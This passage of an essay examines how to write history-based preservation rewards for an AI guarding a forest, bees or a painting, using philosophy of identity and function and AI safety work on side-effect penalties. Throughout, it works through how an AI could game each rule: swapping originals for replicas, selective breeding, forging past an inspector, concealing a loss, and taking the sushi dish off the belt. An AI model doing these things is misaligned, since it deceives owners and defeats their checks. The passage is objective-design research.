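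The problem is what the measure compares. It could instead identify which trees on the plot descend from trees that stood there on the anchor date, and let the species mix change. This would keep the first state as the standard without requiring the forest to stay the same, but the measure would then depend on where the new trees come from.

### Replacements from within

The last of the four rules requires the structure to produce its own replacement parts. New trees must grow from the seed or roots of trees already on the plot, and a wolf's new cells must come from its old ones. The first tree the AI imports breaks this rule, even if it imports only one a year, while natural turnover is allowed at any speed.

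Strictly applied, the rule also fails the untouched forest. Wind carries seed in from the next wood, and jays bury acorns they have gathered elsewhere. The owner has to allow some outside seed, and the AI can use the allowance. It does much less damage with it, however. Suppose the plot replaces 1% of its trees a year and the rule lets 5% of the new ones come from outside. If trees of outside descent breed and die like the rest, and one traces each tree through its seed parent, the share of the forest that descends from the original trees is

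*L*(*t*) = (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^*t* = 0.9995^*t*

It takes almost 1,400 years to fall by half, compared with 69 years for the original trees. An AI could speed up this decline by giving the outside trees more light and leaving the native ones in shade.

Selection is the more serious loophole. Every dog descends from wolves through an unbroken series of births, and breeders needed nothing from outside to turn one into the other. An AI in charge of the plot could pull up every oak seedling and leave every birch, or keep only seedlings that grow fast and straight. Each new tree would still descend from the forest, but after a few generations the owner would have a timber crop. The AI could also fell everything except one oak and let that oak reseed the plot. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict the AI's choice of which trees live and breed, and also keep a loose description of the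 forest, such as a minimum number of parent trees.

The rule is too strict for artifacts, since a ship cannot grow new planks. The nearest equivalent is to let a custodian replace a part only after it has failed. Plutarch's Athenians did this, removing planks as they decayed, whereas the AI in the forest was removing healthy trees. But a custodian who wants to replace a sound plank can leave it in the rain until it rots, so the owner must also require reasonable care of sound parts.

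The table shows how the rules treat the plot over 100 years if the natural death rate is 1%. In the third column, the AI removes only original trees, replaces them with trees of the same species, and keeps all other trees alive.

| Rule | Untouched forest | Ten swaps a year | A way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% new trees in any year | Passes in nearly every year | Passes | Stay below the limit |
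| At least 60% original trees | Fails after about 51 years | Fails in year 41 | Fell 400 trees at once |
| Same species counts as in the first survey | Fails if the mix changes | Passes | Import matching species |
| All new trees from the plot's own seed | Passes if no seed blows in | Fails in year 1 | Choose which seedlings survive |

Only the seed rule distinguishes the two forests correctly, so it is the best candidate for the core of a history condition for living things. The cap is worth keeping too, because it would slow an AI that breeds the forest into something else, which would reduce the harm and might give people time to stop it.

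### What people count as the same thing

The rules also have to fit what owners mean when they ask for something to be preserved. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave people in 22 countries a modern version of Hobbes's story. John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks, and last month he assembled them into a second boat, following the original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, who disagree about which boat that is.

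Of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension check, 64% chose the boat that John had gradually repaired. The proportion varied considerably by location. It was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia, while in Colombia, where the participants were members of the indigenous Nasa people, 71% chose the boat made of old planks. People who chose either boat were confident, with average certainty of about 79 out of 100. Participants with the highest score on a short test of reflective thinking were more evenly divided than those with the lowest, with 58% choosing the repaired boat compared with 76%.

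Rose and colleagues conclude that people have two standards, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights. The 64% figure is only a rough guide to participants' views, because they could not answer "both" or "neither". When later experiments offered "both", between 44% and 71% of participants chose it, making it the most common answer. De Freitas and Rips also describe a study of children and adults in which most participants picked the ship made of old parts. A designer who took a majority vote on the ship of Theseus could get either result by changing the story.

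The psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues Sergey Blok and George Newman tried to explain how people reach such judgments with their causal continuer theory, which Rips describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*. According to the theory, people ordinarily judge by something like Nozick's closest-continuer rule. The shreds of a magazine, for instance, come from the magazine but are probably not close enough to it to be the same magazine.

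In one of their experiments, people read about an iceberg that broke in two and decided which piece, if either, was the original. The researchers varied the sizes of the pieces, and a mathematical version of the theory fitted the answers. But De Freitas and Rips report that in a later iceberg study by Rips, as many as half the participants said both pieces were the original.

A measure that compared rivals the way people do would have the same flaw as Nozick's theory, because the AI could strengthen the imported wood's claim by burning the original trees it had dug up.

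People may also be slow to object to gradual replacement. De Freitas and Rips describe a study by Finlay and Starmans (2022) in which a man called Tom recovers from brain damage after receiving brain tissue from a dead donor. Most participants agreed that Tom's identity had changed when all of his brain tissue came from the donor, but not when 75% did. Brain repair is a sympathetic case, and people might be stricter about trees. But an AI that learned from the approval of people as tolerant as these participants could replace 750 of the 1,000 trees before they objected.

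The reason for a change seems to matter as well as its size. *Putting your money where your self is* cites data on people whose attitudes or beliefs had changed. Participants thought the change made no difference to identity when it came from normal life experience, unlike changes due to brainwashing, accidents or severe illness. In the rowboat story, one friend defends the repaired boat by saying that its new parts came from normal maintenance. The 64% who agreed with her may have been approving of the maintenance, and might have answered differently if John had been replacing sound planks to sell them.

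Function also affects which object people judge to be the original. In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, Zeng and Rips showed 58 students objects that had broken in two, such as a tube that its owner had used for pole vaulting. The students rated from 1 to 5 how likely each piece was to be the original. After allowing for differences in shape and size, pieces that could still do the original's job scored about one point higher than those that could not. They also describe an earlier study by Rose, who told people a version of the ship story in which only one of the two later objects kept the original's function. People tended to choose that one, whether it had the old parts or the new.

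By that standard, the imported trees might count as the old forest if they sheltered the same owls and held the same soil. Whether they would have the same function depends on whether a thing's function is determined only by what it does now or also by how it came to be there.

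## Functions defined by history

Many philosophers of biology think that a thing's function depends on its past. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, while the noise made no difference. Pumping is the heart's selected-effects function, the effect for which past selection favoured hearts. If functions work like this, two things can do the same job equally well and still differ in function. A designer might then tell an original from its replacement by checking the function of each.

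### From Wright to Neander

The philosopher Larry Wright put the idea into two lines in the 1970s. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's formula with separating functions from lucky benefits. The function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z; and
- X's being there results in Z.

A nose holds up spectacles, but people don't have noses for that reason, so on Wright's formula that isn't the nose's function. However, the formula also gives functions to things that have none. Suppose a small rock in a fast stream props up a larger one, and the current would carry the small rock away if it weren't holding up the larger one. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so on Wright's formula that is its function.

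Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, excludes the rock by requiring a history of copying or making. In rough form, an item A has F as its "proper function" if at least one of these is true:

1. A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F partly because of the features A shares with them, and A exists because they did F.
2. Something whose own proper function was to do F produced A, and it normally gets F done by producing things like A.

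Functions of the second type are called derived functions. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues give the example of the stones in a caddis fly larva's case. The stones have no ancestors, but they get a function from the mechanism that builds the case. Similarly, a new tool gets its function from its maker's purpose.

Karen Neander's 1991 definition covers only the parts of organisms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports it, a part's function is to do what earlier parts of its type did, provided that this

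- contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives); and
- caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part.

Under both definitions, a part can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its function comes from what earlier hearts did. This suits a preservation goal, since an AI could not use the failure of a storm-damaged oak's roots as a reason to stop protecting the tree.

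### Functions without offspring

Some things last because of what they do, without leaving copies. For example, the brain keeps some connections between its cells and loses others. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that anyone who accepts selected-effects functions should accept them in such cases too. On this version, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than its alternatives within a population.

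An obvious worry is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet biologists don't think that hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson at first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock wearing away doesn't affect the others. Critics then described rocks that do affect one another, by smashing together as they roll down a mountain.

Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) therefore revised the definition. A population is a collection of individuals of the same type that use common resources and, by doing so, affect one another's ability to use those resources and thus one another's chances of lasting, surviving or reproducing. Rolling rocks damage one another, but not by using up something the others need.

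Trees share resources. If an oak outlived its neighbours because its roots took up water that the other trees also needed, taking up that water might become a function of those particular roots within the oak's lifetime. Garson also thinks it is plausible that some elements of ecosystems acquire functions by outlasting others.

### Two accounts that start from the present

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejects the assumption that a part's function explains why the part is there. On his causal-role account, a part's function is its role in explaining what a larger system can do. A part *x* has the function of doing F in a system *s*, relative to an explanation of how *s* can do G, if *x* can do F in *s* and the explanation succeeds partly by citing this ability.

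The heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen. The pump's origin makes no difference. Cummins points out that artificial pumps have kept blood moving in living animals.

Millikan objects that if a causal role were enough for a function, clouds would have the function of making rain, although they have no purpose. Godfrey-Smith accepts both kinds of function because selected effects help explain why a part exists, while causal roles help explain how the system works.

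Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, complain that a selected-effects function gives no information about what a part contributes now. Their organizational account looks for a loop in the present system. A trait T has a function in a system S if and only if

1. T contributes to maintaining S's organization;
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain T; and
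3. S produces different structures that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart helps keep the body alive, which in turn keeps the heart alive. A candle flame also maintains itself, by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen, but it doesn't produce separate structures with different roles, so nothing in it has a function.

### Machines in place of bees

Suppose the wildflowers in the forest plot depend on wild bumblebees for pollination. An AI removes the bees and releases small, factory-made flying machines that carry pollen between the same flowers. The flowers set as much seed as before.

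On Cummins's account, the bees' function survives completely when we explain how the flowers set seed, but not when we explain how the plot feeds its insect-eating birds, because the birds can't eat the machines. A designer who used this account would have to list every ability of the plot that mattered, and the AI could replace any part whose contribution was missing from the list. This would be another measure based on a description of the plot, though it would describe the plot's abilities rather than its appearance.

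On the organizational account, the machines have no function in the plot. The flowers feed the bees, and the bees help produce the next generation of flowers, but nothing in the plot builds or repairs a machine. The plot has therefore lost a functional part, even though it produces as much seed as before.

This reasoning treats the plot as a self-maintaining system, but in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) say only that the account might possibly allow this for ecosystems. Pollination poses another problem because it benefits future flowers more than present ones. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) extend the account to such cases in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, but Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, cites an objection that the account can explain them only by becoming a historical theory. An AI might also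 get round the account by fuelling its factory with the plot's timber and counting the factory as part of the system, since the forest and the machines would then maintain each other.

On the selected-effects account, moving pollen between flowers may be only a side effect of what bees do, although attracting bees is a function of the petals. Selection probably favoured a bee's hairs because they collect pollen for the bee's young. Pollen that rubs off on the next flower helps the flower, but it gives that bee little advantage over its neighbours, which will also feed on next year's flowers. By contrast, pollination is a derived function of the machines, in Millikan's sense, because the AI built them for it. An owner who asked the AI to "preserve the function of pollination" might therefore have chosen words that fit the machines better than the bees.

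| Account | Function of the machines | What the plot has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Moving pollen, as the bees did | Nothing, if only seed matters |
| Organizational | None, unless the plot helps to maintain them | A part that the plot sustained |
| Selected effects | Pollination for Millikan; Neander's definition doesn't cover machines | All the functions of the bees' own parts |

### Swampman

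On the selected-effects account, the heart of a person's accidental double has no function, although it pumps perfectly well. Many philosophers find this consequence of basing function on history hard to accept. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, which Davidson called Swampman, moves into his house and seems to go on with his work, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson denied that Swampman could recognise his friends, have thoughts or mean anything by the sounds he made. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) sets this story beside one of her own about an accidental double.

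Millikan had already accepted this result in 1989. She compared such a heart to fool's gold, because it shows enough signs of purpose to deceive an expert but lacks the history that produces those signs in real hearts. Her definition is a theory of what functions are, as "water is H2O" is a theory of what water is, so she does not think an odd imaginary case refutes it. She added that nothing remotely as complex as a person has ever come about without the right kind of history.

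Neander's *Swampman meets swampcow* (1996) defends the historical view by arguing that biologists need kinds whose members are alike for a reason, so that they can generalise from one cow to the next. A swampcow, which forms by accident, would resemble other cows only by luck. Some philosophers remain unconvinced, and Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2024) describes theorists of mental representation who still rely on biological functions but no longer base them on selection history.

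A preservation rule is supposed to exclude perfect duplicates. Defining functions by history excludes Swampman, who forms by coincidence, but it may not exclude a duplicate that an AI makes from a scan. Under Millikan's definition, an oak rebuilt from a scan may well be a copy in the required sense. The original oak was there to be scanned partly because its leaves made sugar, and the new leaves share the features that made this possible. The new leaves would then have the function of making sugar, and the rule would admit the copy. Under Neander's definition, whether the new leaves have that function depends on whether the scanned oak is an ancestor of its copy.

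A forest that arose by accident would eventually acquire functions. Its trees would set seed, selection would begin to remove harmful mutations, and after enough generations its leaves would have the ordinary function of leaves. On the organizational account, the forest's parts would have functions much sooner, once the forest was maintaining them.

Until then, a strict rule would assign no value to a thriving forest. If the original had already burned down and an accidental duplicate was sheltering its owls, an AI that cared only about selected-effects functions would have no reason to put out a fire there. The owner also can't rely on Millikan's point that complex things always have the right history, because an AI that could build convincing duplicates would make present appearance a much poorer guide to the past.

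### When a function lapses

An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Godfrey-Smith therefore defines a trait's function by the effects that led recent natural selection to maintain it. On this modern-history view, a trait can lose a function once selection for it stops.

A rule based on recent selection could detect a loss that a test of causal continuity would miss. Suppose an AI protecting a population of bumblebees moves them into a warm shed and feeds them syrup. Each generation still produces the next, and the bees look the same. But a bee that can't find its way home now does as well as one that can, so selection no longer maintains the ability. The rule could detect this loss before the bees had changed much.

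Philosophers disagree about how recent the selection has to be. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors flew. Capraru argues that if a trait's functions depend on what explains its existence, we need a further reason to say that flight is no longer a function of ostrich wings. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg propose dividing a lineage at the points where selection for an effect starts and stops. An owner could use those points to date the loss of a function.

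Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, raises a problem that could cause false alarms. Selection needs variation, and a trait may persist simply because no variants have appeared. If all the bees in an untouched wood navigate equally well, there is no selection for navigation, and it would seem to lose its function although nothing has gone wrong. Schwartz proposes that a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. Navigation would then keep its function in the wood but still lose it in the shed, where finding the way home is useless.

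Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, proposes a weaker version that doesn't require selection. A trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait is hereditary and that effect helped the organism's ancestors survive or reproduce. This also avoids the false alarm, but it would miss the loss in the shed unless the owner counted only recent ancestors.

### Selection under management

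An AI can also leave selection running and change what it favours, as people did when they domesticated animals. Suppose it keeps the bees outdoors but favours queens whose colonies are docile. At first, 1% of queens carry a variant that makes them docile, and the AI ensures that these queens leave 20% more daughters than the rest. If daughters simply inherit the variant from their mothers, the ratio of docile queens to others after *n* generations is

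*R*(*n*) = (1/99) × 1.2^*n*

It reaches 99 to 1 after about 50 generations, which is about fifty years if the bees breed once a year.

All the bees still descend from the wild population. Their wings are still for flying and their hairs for collecting pollen, because bees that did these things badly would still leave fewer young. The docile population would therefore fully satisfy a rule that required only the survival of the original functions. The owner could also forbid new functions, but wild populations acquire them too, for instance when a new disease arrives. The rule would have to separate changes the AI caused from those that would have happened anyway.

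A list of functions can also omit the balance that a population needs to survive. Christie and colleagues describe the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which has an aggressive red-headed form and a black-headed form that puts more effort into raising young. Black-headed birds outnumber red-headed ones by about three to one. Red-headed birds win nesting holes from the others, but they do badly when they mostly meet one another. If an AI kept only the red-headed birds, their aggression could still have the function of defeating rivals, but the models that Christie and colleagues cite imply that the population would collapse.

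An AI could give its pollinating machines the selection history they lack. It might build 10,000 machines that differ slightly in design, provide too few charging stations, and let the machines that had moved the most pollen charge first. It would then scrap the machines that ran out of power and copy the designs that lasted. After several rounds, the remaining designs would exist because earlier machines with the same features had moved pollen well. They would meet Millikan's condition about copies and, because the machines compete for chargers, apparently Garson's revised definition too.

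Garson (2021), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858–1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, rejects as too broad the philosopher Edmond Goblot's early twentieth-century view that selection includes intelligent design. Garson's narrower view might exclude an engineer's choice of the best of several drawings. It would not clearly exclude the charging contest, in which real machines outlast one another, and Garson accepts that artifact selection can produce functions.

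Neander's definition excludes the machines, because they have no genotype and natural selection did not shape them. But the AI could bring in flies from elsewhere, enclose them with the flowers, and ensure that only flies that carried pollen found enough to eat. Natural selection would then shape the flies to carry pollen, so a ban on artificial selection would not prevent the substitution.

### Adding function to continuity

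Function cannot replace causal continuity in a history condition. The flies and the machines can acquire suitable functions, so excluding them because they don't descend from the plot's bees requires a rule about descent. To exclude a scan-and-rebuild copy, the owner still needs the ban on causal histories that pass through a stored description alone. Functions also belong to types of part, so the leaves of another ancient forest have the same functions as the leaves of this one. Selected-effects functions don't help the diamond's owner, because natural selection did not produce the diamond's shape or hardness.

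For living things, function is more useful as an addition to continuity. A rule about descent alone would accept the bees in the shed, but a rule that also required the old functions to continue would reject them. The docile bees are harder to rule out, because they keep the old functions while gaining a new trait. To exclude them, the owner would have to protect the conditions of selection directly. The instruction could name the main pressures on the bees at the anchor date, such as cold winters, predators and competition for nest sites, and forbid the AI to remove them or add breeding preferences of its own.

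That requirement conflicts with ordinary protection. Feeding the bees through a bad spring keeps the lineage alive, but it also spares the bees that store too little food. If the AI drives away every predator, the bees' defences may eventually lose their function. The owner must therefore decide which dangers the AI should leave alone, and when the risk of losing the whole population justifies intervening.

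## Putting history into the reward

A system that chooses plans by their scores will respect a history condition only if breaking the condition lowers the score. The designer therefore has to express continuity as a number and combine it with a score for description. The simplest formula multiplies the two:

reward = continuity × description

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The description score measures how well the current object fits the owner's description. The continuity score is 1 if the object came from the original only through approved steps, and 0 if it did not. Mixed cases fall in between, so a forest in which a tenth of the trees descend from imported stock might score 0.9. Khadangi's test for causal bridges could supply the 0 or 1, and counting the parts that descend from the original could supply the fractions.

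### Multiplying the scores

Suppose an AI looks after a painting that has faded a little and scores 0.9 on description. A perfect replica in fresh colours would score 1.0, so a measure based on description alone favours replacing the original. If the measure also includes continuity, the result depends on how much continuity the designer credits to the replica.

| Object | Continuity | Description | Reward |
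|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faded original | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Replica, no credit for continuity | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Replica, generous credit | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Original canvas after all the paint has flaked off | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI receives less reward for the replica than for the original whenever the replica's continuity score is below 0.9. If a designer gave a very good copy a score of 0.95, the AI would receive more reward by replacing the original with it.

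That limit drops further if the copy is more likely to last than the original. Suppose the odds of lasting fifty years are 70% for the forest and 95% for its replica, as before, and the AI receives the reward only at the end. A forest that scores 0.9 on description then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the replica's is higher if its continuity score is above about 0.66.

Multiplying the scores is better than adding them because the reward is then zero whenever either score is zero. If the scores were added with equal weights, the bare canvas would receive a reward of 0.5, and so would a replica with no continuity.

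Multiplication also has an odd effect on badly damaged things. Suppose the AI replaces a share *x* of a forest's trees with imported ones, and the description score rises steadily from *d* towards 1 as it does so. The reward is

(1 − *x*) × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *x*)

If *d* is 0.9, every import lowers the reward. But if a fire has reduced *d* to 0.3, the reward is highest when the AI replaces about 29% of the trees, which raises it from 0.30 to 0.36. Imports can raise the reward only when *d* is below 0.5. Some owners would welcome the replanting and others would rather wait for the forest's own seed, but an AI maximizing this reward would replant in either case.

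### Paying for what an inspector believes

So far the formula has used the true continuity score, which the owner usually cannot observe. The owner would instead reward the AI according to an inspector's verdict. Suppose the inspector gives a score of 0 to a detected copy and 1 to anything that passes. If a perfect replica passes with probability *p*, the swap has an expected reward of *p*, while the faded original earns 0.9. The swap therefore has the higher expected reward when *p* exceeds 0.9.

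Looking after an original also requires resources, such as guards and climate control. If these reduce the AI's reward by 0.3 and the replica needs neither, keeping the original is worth only 0.6, and the AI gains by swapping once *p* exceeds 0.6. A capable AI can also work to raise *p* and wait until it is high enough.

The owner could add a penalty. If the AI loses 9 for a detected copy instead of earning 0, the swap is worth *p* − 9 × (1 − *p*). For the swap to be the better choice, *p* has to exceed 0.99, or 0.96 if keeping the original reduces the reward by 0.3. But large penalties are dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn a genuine original 10% of the time, keeping it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.09, even before subtracting anything for guards, so an honest custodian would do better to refuse the job.

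The incentives get worse after an accident. If the original burns, an honest report earns 0 from then on, so a secret replica is worth making at almost any chance of success. The owner can counter this by rewarding a prompt and truthful report of a loss. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and keeping the original earns a net 0.6. A reward of 0.5 for an honest report makes confessing better than forging, without making it worthwhile to burn the painting and confess. No reward can do both if *p* exceeds 0.6.

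Another option is to score the AI's plans by its own predictions. A planner that intends to swap the painting can foresee that the later object won't have come from the original, whatever the inspector concludes. If its score depends on that prediction, *p* no longer matters. This works only if the AI's world model tracks the chain of custody and the scoring method extracts that information correctly.

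### Benthall's depth formulas

The closest published precedent for a formula that rewards historical continuity is *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at UC Berkeley's School of Information. He posted it in September 2014, within days of attending a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that MIRI had announced for the 12th in *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014). Benthall asks what goal would lead an all-powerful optimizer to preserve "human history and its evolving continuity".

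Benthall's answer uses logical depth, a measure introduced by the computer scientist Charles Bennett. The logical depth of a string is roughly the least time a computer needs to produce it from a program with no redundancy. A long row of 1s is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its program just contains the string and prints it. A string that lists the answers to many hard logic puzzles is deep because a short program has to solve the puzzles to produce it.

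Let *u* be a description of the universe at some future time, and *h* a description of humanity when someone sets the goal. D(*u*) is the depth of *u*, and D(*u*/*h*) is the time needed to produce *u* when the computer also receives *h* as input. Benthall's first formula was the ratio

*f*(*u*) = D(*u*/*h*) / D(*u*)

This turned out to be backwards. A universe without a trace of humanity is no easier to compute from *h*, so D(*u*/*h*) equals D(*u*) and the ratio reaches its maximum of 1. In the discussion Benthall tried one repair, then saw that he wanted something close to the opposite. His follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposes

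*g*(*u*) = D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*)

The formula measures how much computing time a knowledge of humanity saves. Benthall compares two futures. In one, the processes of human life run on for another couple of thousand years. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and use sunlight to make grey goo, which spreads through the galaxy. He picks a moment in each future at which the universe has the same depth. The quickest way to compute the human future is to pick up human life where it left off, so *h* saves a lot of time. It saves none in the goo future, which has overwritten everything human. With invented numbers, the two formulas give:

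| Future | D(*u*) | D(*u*/*h*) | *f*(*u*) | *g*(*u*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human life continues | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Grey goo | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

The description *h* could include DNA, brain structure, culture and perhaps the whole historical record. Benthall did not try to say which parts of humanity matter, reasoning that whatever people value must be in there somewhere. He knew that no computer can calculate logical depth exactly and hoped others would find safe approximations.

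One commenter objected that the optimizer would repeatedly run *h* through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a string that is hard to predict without doing the calculation. The result would be much easier to compute with *h* than without it, as the formula requires, but it would contain nothing that anyone values about people. Benthall replied that hashing once and filling the universe with the result would limit its depth, but was told that the machine would keep hashing.

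A rough rule that Benthall suggested in the first discussion strengthens the objection. Under this rule, knowing a deep string can save at most about as much time as the string takes to produce, so D(*u*/*h*) is greater than D(*u*) − D(*h*). If so, *g*(*u*) can never exceed D(*h*), however well the future goes. A sealed archive containing the record *h* already comes close to that limit, because *h* takes D(*h*) to produce from scratch and almost no time to copy. Thousands of years of further human history could not score much higher than the archive.

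Another commenter imagined a machine that puts people in stasis pods and then does something else, such as heating the moon. Benthall answered that heating the moon would add entropy but not depth. He conceded, though, that the machine might do better by freezing humanity and making intricate goo, and guessed that D(*u*/*h*) would then be about D(*u*) − D(*h*). If so, the frozen future would also be at the ceiling.

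Another objection was that brains and physical processes are slow ways to compute anything, so the shortest computation would probably bypass them. Benthall suggested measuring depth on a computer that simulates physics, which he thought would rule out shortcuts around physics. He conceded that a brain's process would survive but not necessarily in grey matter, since brains "could be uploaded onto more efficient architecture". Under the history condition, an uploaded brain is a scan-and-rebuild copy. Benthall may be right that it would preserve what matters about a person, but an owner who wanted the original forest could not use a formula that counts an upload as preserving it.

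Someone also asked why a designer with a good enough description *h* shouldn't just give the AI the goal of keeping *h* in existence. Benthall replied that nobody knows how to specify the essence of humanity, but people can collect everything that might be relevant. This is reasonable, but a record can satisfy even a huge description.

Benthall later rejected the scenario behind his proposal in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He argued that an AI could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself, because better predictions also require faster hardware and better data. This argument neither fixes the formula nor counts against it.

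The undated forum essay *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* expresses a related hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity as a rare source of complex patterns to learn from. A commenter replied that a more compliant engineered species, or people forced to be creative, might supply more of them. Rewarding complexity in general gives an AI no reason to prefer the originals.

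### Two kinds of depth

Logical depth depends only on a structure's present description, although it sounds like a measure of history. It is the time taken by the quickest suitable computation that produces the description, whether or not anything like that computation ever happened. An original and a perfect replica have the same description and therefore the same logical depth.

In 1988 the physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed thermodynamic depth, which depends on the route a physical system took. If *p* is the probability of the particular sequence of states that led to the present one, the depth is

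−*k* × log *p*

where *k* is a constant. A system that took ten steps, each of which had a one-in-two chance of going the way it did, has a probability of 1/1,024 and a depth of ten bits. An object that came about by a long series of unlikely steps is deep, and one that forms easily is shallow.

Thermodynamic depth comes nearer to a history condition, because a replica can differ from the original in depth, but the replica may score higher. A forest rebuilt from a scan has the old forest's past plus the scanning, felling and rebuilding. If those extra steps were improbable, they add to its depth. An AI that maximised thermodynamic depth could therefore get more reward by replacing the forest with a copy than by leaving it alone. Depth measures only how much history a thing has, so it doesn't show the owner whether the forest has the right history. The score also depends on how finely someone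 divides the system's possible states, since a more detailed path is less probable.

### Why a penalty for side effects can miss a swap

AI safety researchers have also tried to stop agents from doing damage while they pursue some other task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

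where the baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and β sets how heavily deviations count. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, asks how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. In its simplest form, R(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, and 0 if it cannot. The deviation is the average, over all states *s*, of

max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(now; *s*), 0)

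One worked example has two vases, each of which can be whole or broken, giving four possible states. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. Once the agent has broken one vase, only two are reachable, so the deviation is 2/4, or one half.

Suppose the agent sweeps up the pieces and puts an identical vase in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss this case, but under their definition the deviation is zero if the description of the world records only whether each vase is whole. Both vases are whole again, so the world is back in its baseline state. Their variant for large worlds is even more lenient, because it gives partial credit for reaching states that only resemble the target.

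They do notice a similar gap in a rival measure called empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that swapped a dish of sushi for a vase might keep the same amount of control, and a penalty on lost control would then not apply to the swap.

A label that distinguishes the original vase from a replica can close the gap. Suppose the first vase can be original, broken or replaced by a replica, and the second can be whole or broken, which makes six states. All six are reachable at the start. After the agent replaces the first vase, it can never return to the two states that contain the original, so the deviation is one third. The deviation is the same if the agent breaks the vase and leaves the pieces on the floor, so buying a replica doesn't reduce the penalty. Relative reachability can therefore protect an original, provided that an anchor has put the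 original into the list of states. Even then, a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues intend this, because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

### Removing the motive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an agent's reason to interfere with something instead of penalising it for the damage. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The agent gets no credit for anything it achieves through its effects on the delicate part. When it evaluates an action, it assumes that the delicate part will develop as it would have under some default behaviour.

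Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent could push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so the short way looks worthless and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent will use the short way.

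One could apply this to the museum by treating the inspector's opinion as delicate. The AI would then value every plan as if the inspector's opinion were what it would have been under ordinary care, so neither forging a certificate nor keeping the original would raise its reward through that opinion. With the verdict fixed at "genuine", the AI gets a reward of 0.9 for the faded original and 1.0 for the replica, so it does better by swapping them even if the inspector is certain to detect the swap. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on the painting's true history independently of the inspector's opinion, and the owner hired an inspector because there was no way to arrange that.

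The method suits an AI whose task is something other than protecting the structure. Suppose an AI is planning a road and would get more reward by felling the protected forest. If the forest is the delicate part, the AI values each route as if the trees will still be standing, and plans around them. It has no motive to fell them, but also none to put out a fire, and runoff from the road might poison the soil. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

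They tested this in a simulated article recommender, treating users' preferences as the delicate part. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. None stopped it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The objective is also hard to estimate, because experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single step. A designer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

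### Incentives that the condition creates

Rewarding continuity gives the AI a reason to prevent any change. It could seal the painting in a dark box, where the painting would keep its continuity score of 1.0 and its description score of 0.9 for centuries without anyone seeing it. In the forest, it might kill every seedling whose parentage was uncertain. Krakovna and colleagues produced a small version of this behaviour in a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only had to walk to a goal. When relative reachability or a similar penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

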